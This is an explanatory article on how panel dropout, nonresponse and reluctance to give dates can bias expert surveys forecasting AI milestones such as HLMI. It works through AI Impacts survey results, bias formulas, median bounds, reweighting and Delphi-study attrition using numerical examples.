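# Biases in expert surveys of AI timelines: panel dropout and reluctance to give dates

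## Expert surveys on when AI will reach a milestone

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, meaning some defined capability. A milestone can be as narrow as folding laundry or as broad as outperforming people at every kind of work. One common way to produce a timeline is to survey AI researchers and condense their answers into a single year, which journalists and policy analysts then quote. Some of the researchers surveyed never answer, and some who do answer avoid naming a date. If their forecasts would have been systematically earlier or later than those collected, the published year is a poor summary of expert opinion, even if it turns out to be correct.

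### Why researchers ask experts for dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for surveying AI researchers, that they know the technology and have watched it progress, so their guesses should be better informed than most. The paper also gives many of the arguments against relying on them: AI researchers are not trained forecasters, specialists in other fields have often forecast badly, and respondents disagree so widely that only some of them can be near the truth.

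Other forecasting methods also have problems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review expert surveys, prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and human researchers directed and checked it.) They conclude that, across the whole field, too few predictions have come due for anyone to score the forecasters properly. Explicit models also still require judgment. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review of such models in which the median arrival year ran from 2052 to later than 3000, depending on the model.

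Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that runs the longest series of these surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she argues more pragmatically that any policy on a technology is already a bet on how that technology will develop, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever sets the policy. She also warns readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

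Few forecasts have resolved, and nobody can yet compare the predicted year of human-level AI with the real one. For now, readers have to judge a survey largely by how its organisers collected and combined the answers, including how they handled missing ones.

### What the questions ask

The AI Impacts surveys use two milestones for human-level AI. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The instructions tell respondents to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." A forecast of HLMI in 2047 is therefore about what machines could do that year, not how widely employers will have adopted them.

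The second milestone, full automation of labour (FAOL), is the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The wording respondents saw includes the same instruction to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so Sarma and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

In the 2023 survey, the combined answers gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although the two definitions nearly coincide, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know why the forecasts differ. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption about undisrupted science, and that respondents who got the FAOL question had to first give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher)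 and name a job that they expected to be among the last to go. The gap of about seventy years is larger than most distortions that a few missing experts could plausibly cause, so comparisons between surveys have to use the same definition.

Each milestone question also comes in two formats. Suppose Ines, an imaginary researcher answering in October 2023, thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving by 2035. In the fixed-probabilities format, AI Impacts would ask her in how many years she expects the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and she might write 5, 12 and 30. In the fixed-years format, it would ask her how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, and she might write 40, 75 and 95 percent. Both sets of answers express roughly the same belief, but real respondents who get the fixed-years format give later forecasts on average.

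AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains how the organisers turn such answers into one date. Every respondent supplies three points, each a year paired with a probability. The organisers fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points. The fitted curve F<sub>i</sub>(t) gives the probability that respondent i assigns to the milestone arriving by year t. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

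F(t) = [F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 percent, not the year that the middle respondent named. Some respondents never name a year for a 50 percent chance. If someone answers 5, 10 and 20 percent for 10, 20 and 40 years, the year comes from extrapolating the fitted curve past 40 years.

The way survey answers are summarized can shift a date noticeably. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the 2016 survey, reports a median answer of 100 years, or about 2116, for a 50 percent chance of FAOL. Grace and colleagues give 2136 for the same survey. Their figure pools both question formats, while the 100 years appears to come from the fixed-probabilities format alone, so averaging curves may not explain the whole twenty-year difference.

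### Four survey designs

The simplest design is a one-time survey, in which the organisers list experts, question them once and publish the results. Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013 and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

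A repeated cross-section, such as the AI Impacts series, puts the same questions to a newly drawn sample each time. Some researchers may take part twice, but the design does not require finding the same people again, only keeping the wording constant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reused almost all of the 2016 questions, whereas a 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues changed many of them, including the definition of HLMI, so its dates are hard to compare with those in the series.

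In a panel, the organisers survey the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a recent survey round, in which one milestone was an AI model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of reaching that milestone by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

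A Delphi study also surveys the same people more than once, but it gives them feedback between rounds. Experts answer anonymously, the organisers send them a summary of the group's answers, and each expert may then revise. An expert who changes a date between rounds may therefore be responding to the group's answers rather than to developments in AI.

Panels and Delphi studies allow organisers to follow one person's forecast over time, but participants drop out. A repeated cross-section has no members to lose between surveys, but it cannot track individuals, so when its headline date moves, organisers cannot tell from the date alone whether researchers have changed their minds or different researchers have answered.

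### The AI Impacts series

The series is the best-known source of dates for human-level AI. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50 percent.

| Survey | When people answered | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

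The dates for the first three surveys come from a journal paper by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, and the dates given here for it come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. For the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives 2059 and the journal paper gives 2060. The table uses the journal paper's date, and the one-year difference does not affect anything that follows.

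The predicted HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, and another five years earlier before the end of 2024. The predicted date was 45 years away at the time of the first survey and 18 years away at the time of the fourth. The FAOL dates moved 28 years later before they started to move earlier.

It is unclear how much of the big jump reflects researchers changing their minds. In 2023, Grace and colleagues expanded their invitations from authors at two machine-learning conferences to authors at six publication venues, which could have brought in people with shorter timelines. The new venues are an unlikely explanation, though, because respondents from the original two conferences had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. This comparison covers only people who responded, so it can't show whether the researchers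 who chose to answer in 2023 differed from those who chose to answer in 2022.

If missing experts shift the HLMI date by a year, that shift is small compared with how far the date has moved since 2022. A ten-year shift would be nearly as large as the jump that drew so much attention. Another limitation is that the latest dates were published more than eighteen months after the experts gave their answers.

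### Where an answer can go missing

Ines's forecast can fail to reach the published result at several points, and it helps to keep them apart because the possible remedies differ.

Ines may never receive an invitation. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts listed people who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. If Ines's company kept her research private that year, she was not on the list. Survey researchers call this a coverage problem, because the invitation list leaves out some of the experts whose views the survey should represent. Reminders would not fix it, since they only go to people who were invited. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey think their sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

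If the invitation does arrive, Ines may decline it, as most people do (15 percent of those AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part). This nonresponse includes people who delete the email and people who open the questionnaire, look at the first few pages and close it without answering anything. The second group is more likely to bias the results, because they may have been reacting to the questions. Those who ignored the 2023 invitation knew little about what the questions would be, since it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts.

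An expert may also stop halfway through the survey. The organisers then have her early answers but not the rest, which may include her date for the milestone. They can still compare her early answers with those of people who finished.

A participant may also finish the survey without giving a usable answer to a particular question, such as by leaving the date blank. This is called item nonresponse. Many blank fields in a dataset have nothing to do with reluctance, however. AI Impacts asks each respondent a random selection of questions to keep the questionnaire short, which is the main reason that only 1,714 of the 2,778 participants contributed to the 2023 HLMI forecast and 774 to the FAOL forecast. Random assignment does not favour early or late forecasters, whereas people who choose to skip a question might have given different dates from those who answer it.

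Ines could write "after 2100" or "never" instead of leaving the answer blank. Statisticians call this kind of answer right-censored, meaning that it places the event after some point, or denies that it will happen, without naming a year. An analyst who discards it along with the blanks removes a late forecast from the sample. The fixed-years format partly avoids this problem, because someone who thinks HLMI is centuries away can enter a very low percentage for each year.

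In a panel or Delphi study, an expert may answer the first round in full and not return for the second. This loss of members between rounds or waves is called attrition. Unlike in ordinary nonresponse, the organisers already have the first forecasts of the people who left, so they can check whether those people started out with earlier or later dates than the people who stayed. They cannot see how the views of those who left changed afterwards, which is a serious gap when the average forecast can move by thirteen years in little more than a year.

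None of these losses proves that a published date is wrong. A survey can find the right year with replies from only one expert in seven if the other six think much the same, and it can miss the year despite a high response rate if the few absentees hold extreme views. The evidence therefore has to show whether the missing experts hold different views about timing from those who answer and, if so, whether survey organisers can correct for the difference. They could recruit in another way or reweight the replies, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the group it should represent. If company researchers reply half as often as academics, for example, an analyst can count each company reply twice to restore the balance, but this corrects the date only if the company researchers who replied think like those who did not.

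## How missing experts and missing dates can move a forecast

Survey statisticians work out how far missing forecasts can shift a published date by assuming that each expert has a response probability, the chance that her forecast reaches the results. Analysts cannot observe these probabilities and can at best estimate them, but they can use them to write the error as a formula.

### The bias of an average

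Bethlehem (2012), in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, gives the formula for an average. Call the year that expert k would name Y<sub>k</sub>, and her response probability ρ<sub>k</sub>. The mean of the answers that arrive then differs from the mean of everyone's answers by approximately

bias ≈ Cov(ρ, Y) / ρ̄

Here ρ̄ is the average response probability among all the experts the survey should represent. The covariance, Cov(ρ, Y), measures whether experts who are more likely to respond also tend to name later years. To calculate it, we multiply each expert's difference from the average response probability by their difference from the average forecast, then average the products. A negative covariance means that experts with earlier forecasts tend to respond more readily, so the published mean is too early.

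Suppose half of all experts expect a milestone in 2035 and half expect it in 2055, so the mean forecast is 2045. The early half have a 20 percent chance of answering the survey, and the late half have a 10 percent chance. Early experts are 5 percentage points more likely than average to answer and their forecast is 10 years earlier than average, while the reverse is true of late experts. The covariance between response probability and forecast is then −0.5, and dividing it by the average response probability of 0.15 gives a bias of −3.3 years. A direct count gives the same result. With 1,000 experts in each half, 200 early experts and 100 late ones would answer, and their mean forecast would be 2041.7.

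If 15 percent of each half had answered, the response rate would have been just as low, but the covariance and the bias would have been zero. A survey with a high response rate can also have a large bias. If 90 percent of the early half and 50 percent of the late half answer, the response rate is 70 percent, but the mean is still 2.9 years too early.

A low response rate does leave more room for error. Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities*, derives the largest bias possible at a given rate:

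largest bias = S<sub>Y</sub> × √(1/ρ̄ − 1)

S<sub>Y</sub> is the standard deviation of the forecasts, which measures how widely they spread. At a response rate of 60 percent, the mean can be off by at most 0.82 standard deviations. At the 15 percent that Grace and colleagues report for 2023, the limit is about 2.4. In Bethlehem's extreme example, 170,000 of 12.8 million Dutch adults filled in an open web survey, and the limit is 8.6. The formula does not include the number of respondents, so a large sample alone does not lower the limit. Errors as large as these limits are far from typical, because they require that some people are certain to answer, the rest are certain not to, and only their forecasts determine which group they are in.

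Surveys on other subjects suggest that the response rate is a poor guide to nonresponse bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the two. It also describes how the Pew Research Center ran a quick survey with a 25 percent response rate alongside a more thorough one that reached 50 percent. In 77 of 84 comparisons, the results were statistically indistinguishable, and the other seven differed by 4 to 8 percentage points. These findings don't show that AI surveys are unbiased, because nonresponse can bias some questions in a survey and not others. Willingness to answer could be unrelated to most political opinions and still depend on what someone thinks about HLMI.

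The formula applies to the AI Impacts method because that method averages probabilities, whereas a list of years that includes "never" has no mean. For any year t, Y<sub>k</sub> becomes the probability that the expert gives to the milestone arriving by then. Suppose half of all experts put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 60 percent and half at 40 percent, with response probabilities of 20 and 10 percent respectively, as before. The average is 50 percent over all experts but 53.3 percent over respondents. If the average curve rises by about one percentage point a year around that time, the survey's even-odds date will be roughly three years too early.

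Small differences in willingness to answer also compound, because a forecast must pass through several stages to reach the results. In the earlier example, suppose that 90 percent of respondents who expect 2035 give a usable date, but only 50 percent of those who expect 2055 do. The chance that an expert's forecast reaches the results is then 18 percent for the 2035 half and 5 percent for the 2055 half, and the bias grows from −3.3 to −5.7 years.

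### Why an expert is missing

Whether an analyst can correct the error depends on why the forecasts are missing. *Multiple imputation for estimation of an occurrence rate in cohorts with attrition*, a methods paper with examples from fertility treatment, distinguishes three cases, all of which also apply to expert surveys.

Forecasts are missing completely at random when the chance of losing one does not depend on the expert or her views, as when a faulty mail server loses every tenth invitation. The survey becomes smaller and less precise, but the expected bias is zero. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls it implausible to assume that data are missing completely at random when people don't take part in a voluntary survey.

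Forecasts are "missing at random" if, among experts who share the traits an analyst has on record, the chance of losing a forecast does not depend on the forecast itself. The name is confusing because the condition is weaker than it sounds, and the chance may still depend on those traits. For example, if company researchers reply less often than academics only because they are busier, an analyst who knows who works where can compensate. Little and Gelman (1997), in *Modeling Differential Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, describe missing at random as the standard assumption in analysing surveys.

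Forecasts are missing not at random if experts with the same recorded traits are more or less likely to answer depending on what they would forecast. Ines might delete the invitation because she thinks HLMI is nonsense, while a colleague with the same job and publication record answers because he expects it soon. The analyst has no data that would tell them apart. The National Research Council reports a real case from surveys of volunteering. People who volunteer answer surveys more often than people who don't, even within every demographic group, so adjusting for demographics cannot remove the bias.

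A panel records each expert's first-round forecast, so if an expert leaves because she wrote "never" in the first round and felt out of place, her departure can count as missing at random. It can't if she leaves because she changed her mind between the rounds, since the panel has no record of her new view.

A survey's own answers cannot show which of the last two cases applies. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, points out that the data cannot refute the assumption that answers are missing at random, since a test would require the missing answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared demographic data for respondents and a random sample of nonrespondents, which ruled out a large bias from the traits measured but not from anything else.

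### One hundred experts

Most people quote a survey's median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. As answers go missing, the median can stay the same for a while and then jump. In a panel of 100 experts where 20 each answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and "never", the 50th and 51st answers are both 2045, so the median is 2045.

If the analyst discards the "never" answers because they contain no year, 80 answers remain, and the middle two are 2035 and 2045. The median is conventionally halfway between them, at 2040, although nobody named that year. (Software that takes the lower of the two middle answers would report 2035.) If half of the 2060 group then drops out, 70 answers remain and the median falls to 2035. Together, these two omissions move the median ten years earlier, even though no expert has changed her mind.

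| Answers in the calculation | Total weight | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 experts | 100 | 2045 |
| "Never" discarded | 80 | 2040 |
| "Never" discarded, half of the 2060 group gone | 70 | 2035 |
| The same 70, with the remaining 2060 answers counted twice | 80 | 2040 |
| The same, with the 20 "never" answers put back | 100 | 2045 |

Counting each of the ten remaining 2060 experts twice makes up for the ten who are missing, but it brings the median back only to 2040. Reweighting can't restore the "never" group, because the sample has no "never" answers left to weight. To get back to 2045, the analyst has to keep the "never" answers as right-censored, placed after every date in the list. In this example, that would be enough without any reweighting, because the 20 "never" answers bring the total to 90, and the middle two are both 2045.

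If the median forecast is 2045, the answers "2060", "after 2100" and "never" all affect it in the same way, because they all fall after it. "Not before 2040" is less useful because it could mean a date on either side of 2045. If more than half of the panel says "never", there is no median date, and a report that gives one has left out some of the answers.

An analyst who discarded "never" answers can add them back to the forecast. But if sceptics never opened the questionnaire, the organiser has no answers to add and may not know that those sceptics exist.

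### Which experts fall silent

In the example, the missing experts are those who forecast late dates. This might happen in a real survey because someone who thinks a question about HLMI is confused has little reason to answer it. Müller and Bostrom worried about this in their survey and quoted a conference keynote speaker who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". If sceptics like this speaker are the ones who don't respond, the published date is too early.

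Missing experts and missing dates can also make a forecast too late. The organisers think the 2024 AI Impacts survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies. If those staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the published date is too late. An employee with a very short timeline may also hesitate to report it if it could look like a hint about her employer's plans.

In the hundred-expert panel, losing the 20 people who said 2030 moves the median 7.5 years later, from 2045 to 2052.5, while losing the 20 who said "never" moves it five years earlier. The first shift is larger because the later answers are further apart, so moving the same number of places along the list covers more years. Losing both groups leaves the median at 2045.

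*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* raises another possibility, that researchers with strong views of any kind are more likely to fill out a survey. The median could then be about right even though the survey exaggerates how much experts disagree. Determining the direction of the bias in each survey therefore requires evidence about who was missing, not just a general suspicion that sceptics don't answer.

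### How far off the median could be

An analyst who knows nothing about the missing experts can still calculate how wrong the median could be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, in which the analyst reports every value that fits the data instead of a single estimate.

Suppose 80 of 100 panel members stay and 20 leave. If all 20 leavers would have named earlier dates than every stayer, the 50th answer in the full panel belongs to the 30th stayer, who stands at the 37.5th percentile of the stayers (30 out of 80). If all 20 would have named later dates, the 50th answer belongs to the 50th stayer, at the 62.5th percentile. The full panel's median must lie between those two. In general, if a share p of the panel stays, the median lies between the stayers' quantiles at

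1 − 0.5/p and 0.5/p

If 90 percent of experts stay, the full panel's median could fall anywhere from about the 44th to the 56th percentile of the remaining answers. If 60 percent stay, the range widens to about the 17th to the 83rd. In the hundred-expert panel without its "never" group, the bounds are 2035 and 2045. The true median is 2045, the upper bound, because all the missing experts are in the "never" group, which counts as later than any date.

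If fewer than half of the members stay, their answers put no limit on the full panel's median, because those who left could form a majority on either side. If exactly half stay, the limits depend on how the median is defined. Molinari defines it as the earliest point by which at least half of the answers fall, so the latest date given by anyone who stayed is still an upper limit, but there is no lower limit. Under the halfway convention used above, there is no limit in either direction.

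For a one-time survey with a 15 percent response rate, the answers alone put no limits on the median date among all the researchers invited. They put only loose limits on the average probability. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 50 percent by 2047. The average over all invited researchers would be 7.5 percent if everyone who did not answer would have said 0 percent, and 92.5 percent if they would all have said 100 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the people who did not answer. Having more respondents would not narrow this range unless they made up a larger share of those invited.

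A modest assumption can narrow the range considerably. Vazquez-Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest (1999), in *Nonparametric Bounds on the Income Distribution in the Presence of Item Nonresponse*, studied a Dutch household survey in which 8 percent of 2,207 adults did not declare their income. They calculated bounds with no assumptions, then tightened them by assuming that people with high incomes are more likely to withhold the figure. For an AI panel, the matching assumption would be that the experts who leave tend to expect later dates than those who stay. The stayers' median then becomes the lower limit. With 80 percent staying, the range shrinks to between the stayers' 50th and 62.5th percentiles, or 2040 to 2045 in the example. An analyst who thought that the leavers had shorter timelines would instead keep the part of the range below the stayers' median.

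Assuming that the answers are missing at random is enough to give a single date. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the choice of how much to assume as a trade-off between precision and credibility, with a "vast middle ground" between assuming nothing and assuming enough for one answer. Statistical agencies face the same choice. They normally publish single figures for US median household income, the family poverty rate and the unemployment rate, but Manski (2016) calculated assumption-free ranges for all three. The organisers of an AI panel could print such a range next to the median, and it might be narrow enough to be useful for a panel that keeps nine in ten of its members.

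However, these bounds account only for attrition. They give a range for the original panel's median, but that panel may already have been a skewed selection of experts.

### Changed minds and changed membership

When a panel's median moves between waves, the analyst can work out how much of the change comes from people who revised their forecasts and how much from people who left or joined. Let M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> be the medians of everyone who answered the first and second waves, and let S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> be the medians in each wave of only those who answered both. Then

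M<sub>2</sub> − M<sub>1</sub> = (S<sub>2</sub> − S<sub>1</sub>) + (S<sub>1</sub> − M<sub>1</sub>) + (M<sub>2</sub> − S<sub>2</sub>)

The first bracket is the change among people who stayed, the second is the effect of departures, and the third is the effect of arrivals. The equation holds for means as well as medians because the middle terms cancel.

In the example of the hundred experts, the first-wave median is 2045. The "never" group leaves before the second wave. The 80 who stay had a first-wave median of 2040, and each now gives a date two years earlier than before, so their new median is 2038. The organisers also recruit 20 new members, who all say 2030, and this pulls the second-wave median down to 2033. The published median has moved 12 years earlier. Two of those years come from changed minds, five from departures and five from arrivals. A headline saying that experts had brought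 their forecasts forward by 12 years would be wrong, because each expert who stayed moved by only two years and the new members gave no forecast in the first wave.

Economists know this problem from surveys of professional forecasters, whose members change over time. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, document it in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They warn against reading changes in the group average as changes in expectations and recommend following each forecaster's own predictions over time. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, found that entry and exit can also have a large effect on how well combined forecasts perform. Both papers deal with macroeconomic variables such as inflation, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right. HLMI forecasters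 don't get such quick feedback, so differences between individuals may last longer and a change of membership may matter more.

The split measures how the stayers' views changed, but the leavers' views may have changed differently. If the experts who shortened their timelines most took demanding jobs at AI companies and stopped answering, S<sub>2</sub> − S<sub>1</sub> would understate how far opinion in the original panel had moved. The organisers would need to contact at least some of the leavers to find out.

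### The logic of reweighting

Reweighting tries to undo unequal response probabilities. If company researchers have a 25 percent chance of replying, each one who replies stands for four, herself and three colleagues who stayed silent. Inverse-probability weighting applies this rule to everyone by giving each reply a weight of one divided by its probability. *On application of a response propensity model to estimation from web samples* (2019) writes the resulting estimate of the mean as

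estimated mean = (1/N) × Σ y<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>)

The sum runs over the respondents, and N is the size of the population. π<sub>i</sub> is the chance that the organisers invite expert i, and p<sub>i</sub> is the chance that she replies if invited. The organisers set π<sub>i</sub>, which equals 1 if they invite everybody. They have to estimate p<sub>i</sub>, usually with a logistic regression, a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from known traits. For this they need data such as employer, country or number of citations, both for the people who replied and for those who did not. In a panel, the model can also use the first-round answers. *Going beyond the mean in examining relationships of adolescent non-cognitive skills* describes the procedure for a long-running study that lost many participants between adolescence and adulthood. The remaining participants who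 most resemble those who left get the largest weights.

Post-stratification is simpler. The analyst sorts the respondents into groups whose true sizes she knows, then scales each group's weight until the sample has the right proportions. She needs only the group totals, not a record of who refused. But she can use only traits with known totals, and no census of AI researchers exists to supply them.

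Suppose a field has 60 academics, who all expect a milestone in 2050, and 40 company researchers, who all expect it in 2035. The mean for the whole field is 2044. If half of the academics (30) and a quarter of the company researchers (10) reply, the unweighted mean of their answers is 2046.25. Giving each academic's answer a weight of 2 and each company researcher's a weight of 4 brings the mean back to 2044. Both methods give these weights.

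In a variation on this example, twenty of the company researchers expect 2030 and never reply, while the other twenty expect 2040 and half of them reply. The true mean is still 2044, and the analyst still receives 30 academic answers and 10 company answers, so she calculates the same weights as before. Her weighted mean is 2046, which is closer than the unweighted 2047.5 but still two years too late. The response rates are the same as in the case where weighting gave the true mean.

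The method failed because it relies on two assumptions. Within each group, the people who reply must forecast like the people who don't, which is the missing-at-random condition. Every kind of expert must also have some chance of replying, since weighting can't represent a group with no respondents. When both assumptions hold, reweighting can work well. In a US education survey cited by the National Research Council, women answered more often than men, and weighting by sex fixed the problem. Adding traits to the model can make the first assumption more believable, but it also divides the sample into smaller groups. If only two of the 40 company researchers had replied, each reply would count as twenty, and one unusual forecast could move the result by years.

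Some methods are designed to correct for answers that are missing because of what the answer would have been. They require a measure of how willing each respondent was to take part. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) uses respondents' own ratings of their interview in an American election survey for this. It estimates how answers change from the most to the least cooperative respondents and extends that trend to the people who refused. For one question about whether things had gotten worse, the correction shifted the results only modestly. An AI survey could try the same with the number of reminders each expert needed before answering. This would work only if the trend continued among those who never answered, and a researcher who replies after the third reminder because she was travelling may have little in common with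 one who never replies because she thinks the questionnaire is absurd.

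## Dropout in Delphi studies

Organisers of a Delphi study usually hope that the experts' answers will converge from one round to the next, and they tend to read convergence as growing agreement. But answers also converge when people with unusual views drop out. To tell which has happened, organisers have to compare the first-round answers of the experts who dropped out with those of the experts who stayed, and few publish that comparison.

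### How the rounds work

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation whose staff first used it mainly to forecast developments in science and technology. *Delphi Critique* (Sackman, 1975) describes the standard procedure in detail in order to criticise it.

The director of the study sends each expert a questionnaire, and the experts never meet. The director then summarises the answers, usually with a median and a measure of their spread. For dates, the measure is often the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. In the second round, the experts receive this summary with the questions and may change their answers. The director may also ask experts outside the middle half to justify their answers in writing, and may pass some of these arguments on to the rest of the panel. The rounds continue until the director decides that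 another would bring little further agreement.

Some of these steps could drive dissenters away. Suppose Ines gives 2035 as her even-odds year for HLMI, and the middle half of the panel runs from 2040 to 2060. When the second questionnaire arrives, she learns she is in the minority and may have to write a defence of her date, whereas a colleague who said 2050 only has to confirm his. She might decide the study isn't worth the trouble. But she might also become more interested, because she now has people to persuade, so we can't tell from the procedure alone whether dissenters leave more often.

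Sackman points out that only the first-round answers are independent, because panelists have seen what the group thinks before they give any later answer. A fair comparison of panelists who drop out with those who stay therefore has to use first-round answers.

### How departures can look like agreement

Suppose 12 experts answer the first round with 2028, 2030, 2035, 2040, 2042, 2044, 2046, 2048, 2050, 2060, 2080 and "never". The table shows the result of that round and three possible outcomes of the final round.

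| Round | Answers | Median | Middle half | Width in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 12 | 2045 | 2037.5 to 2055 | 17.5 |
| Final round, after the two earliest and two latest experts leave | 8 | 2045 | 2041 to 2049 | 8 |
| Final round, after those four stay but move to 2040, 2042, 2048 and 2050 | 12 | 2045 | 2041 to 2049 | 8 |
| Final round, after only the two latest experts leave | 10 | 2043 | 2035 to 2048 | 13 |

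If the four outlying experts leave, the spread falls by more than half even though nobody has changed their mind. The median and the middle half of the answers would be the same if the four had stayed and adopted the majority view. A reader who sees only those figures cannot tell whether the outlying experts were persuaded or left. The drop in the number of answers shows that some people left, but not what they thought.

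The organiser can check for convergence by recalculating the first-round spread for only the eight experts who stayed. That spread was already 8 years, so their answers have not converged. She could also include each dropout's last answer in the final calculation, which would bring the spread back to 17.5 years.

As in the hundred-expert panel, the median changes only when more panelists drop out from one side of it than the other. In the last row of the table, it shifts earlier by two years.

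### Early forecasts and Sackman's critique

At least one Delphi study has asked experts for the dates of AI milestones. In a 1964 RAND study, Gordon and Helmer asked a panel of experts to forecast 25 developments in automation, several of which would now count as AI milestones, including grammatically correct automatic translation and a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The chart of the results has a "Never" position after the last year, so it can show right-censored answers.

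According to Sackman, Gordon and Helmer used only medians, quartiles and some scatter plots in their analysis. Medians and quartiles can't show whether any experts who left had expected different dates from those who stayed.

Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and found only one that looked at the people who dropped out. In that 1972 study, Bedford surveyed 26 experts and 25 housewives over two rounds about future communication services in the home. The dropouts had answered fewer questions than those who stayed. They were also considerably more critical of the study as a whole and of how useful its questions were. Some of their criticism was about a lack of attention to sociological and psychological considerations.

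This is evidence that dropouts can have different attitudes from the people who finish, but Sackman doesn't compare the two groups' forecasts. Someone who thinks a questionnaire neglects psychology might expect the public to adopt new services slowly, and so give later dates. But she might also agree with the other panelists' dates and just find the questions tedious.

Sackman suspected that people who dislike the questionnaire or doubt the first-round results leave more often, while the director's personal acquaintances tend to stay. Directors also have an incentive to recruit acquaintances, who refuse less often, and such a panel may think alike from the start. If a report doesn't explain how the director chose the experts or how many left, a reader has two reasons to distrust its consensus. These arguments are plausible, but Sackman wanted institutions to abandon Delphi altogether, and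 his only evidence on dropout was Bedford's study.

He also cites a 1969 study in which McLoughlin compared two groups of experts who had separately forecast the same 55 events. For events that they expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. Two panels could therefore easily differ by two years without any dropout, so the two-year shift in the last row of the table would be hard to detect. The ordinary variation is probably larger for more distant events, since Martino, a defender of the method, found in many Delphi studies that experts' dates spread out more as the expected year gets further away.

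### Typical losses in medicine

Medical researchers use Delphi studies to agree on treatment guidelines and on core outcome sets, which are lists of the results that every clinical trial of a condition should measure. To choose a core outcome set, doctors, researchers and sometimes patients typically rate how important each possible outcome is, see how others rated it, and rate it again.

Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011) reviewed 15 Delphi studies in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*. In five, every participant answered every round. The reviewers could work out the attrition rate for only 11 of the 15, and none had published the results for every outcome in every round. Readers therefore could not check how far opinion on each outcome had moved, or whether dropout explained the change.

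Sinha and colleagues warn that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, which would make the final agreement look stronger than it is. They give this as a reason to prevent dropout, but their review does not measure how often dissenters leave. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) repeat this long-standing warning, also without data, in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an editorial on Delphi studies in critical care. They add that the people who leave may simply be busier or less invested in the topic, and that organisers seldom report dropout openly.

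Dropout varies a lot between panels. Five of the panels that Sinha and colleagues reviewed lost nobody. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, a study of care for young people with serious emotional disorders, lost about half of its panel between two rounds.

*Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, a protocol for a study of physical restraints in intensive care, describes attrition of up to 20 percent as generally acceptable but notes that no strict threshold exists. Forecasts still have considerable room for error at that level, because when experts disagree by decades, the bounds for a panel that keeps 80 percent of its members can span many years. A rule of thumb about the attrition rate also doesn't account for who left, which matters more.

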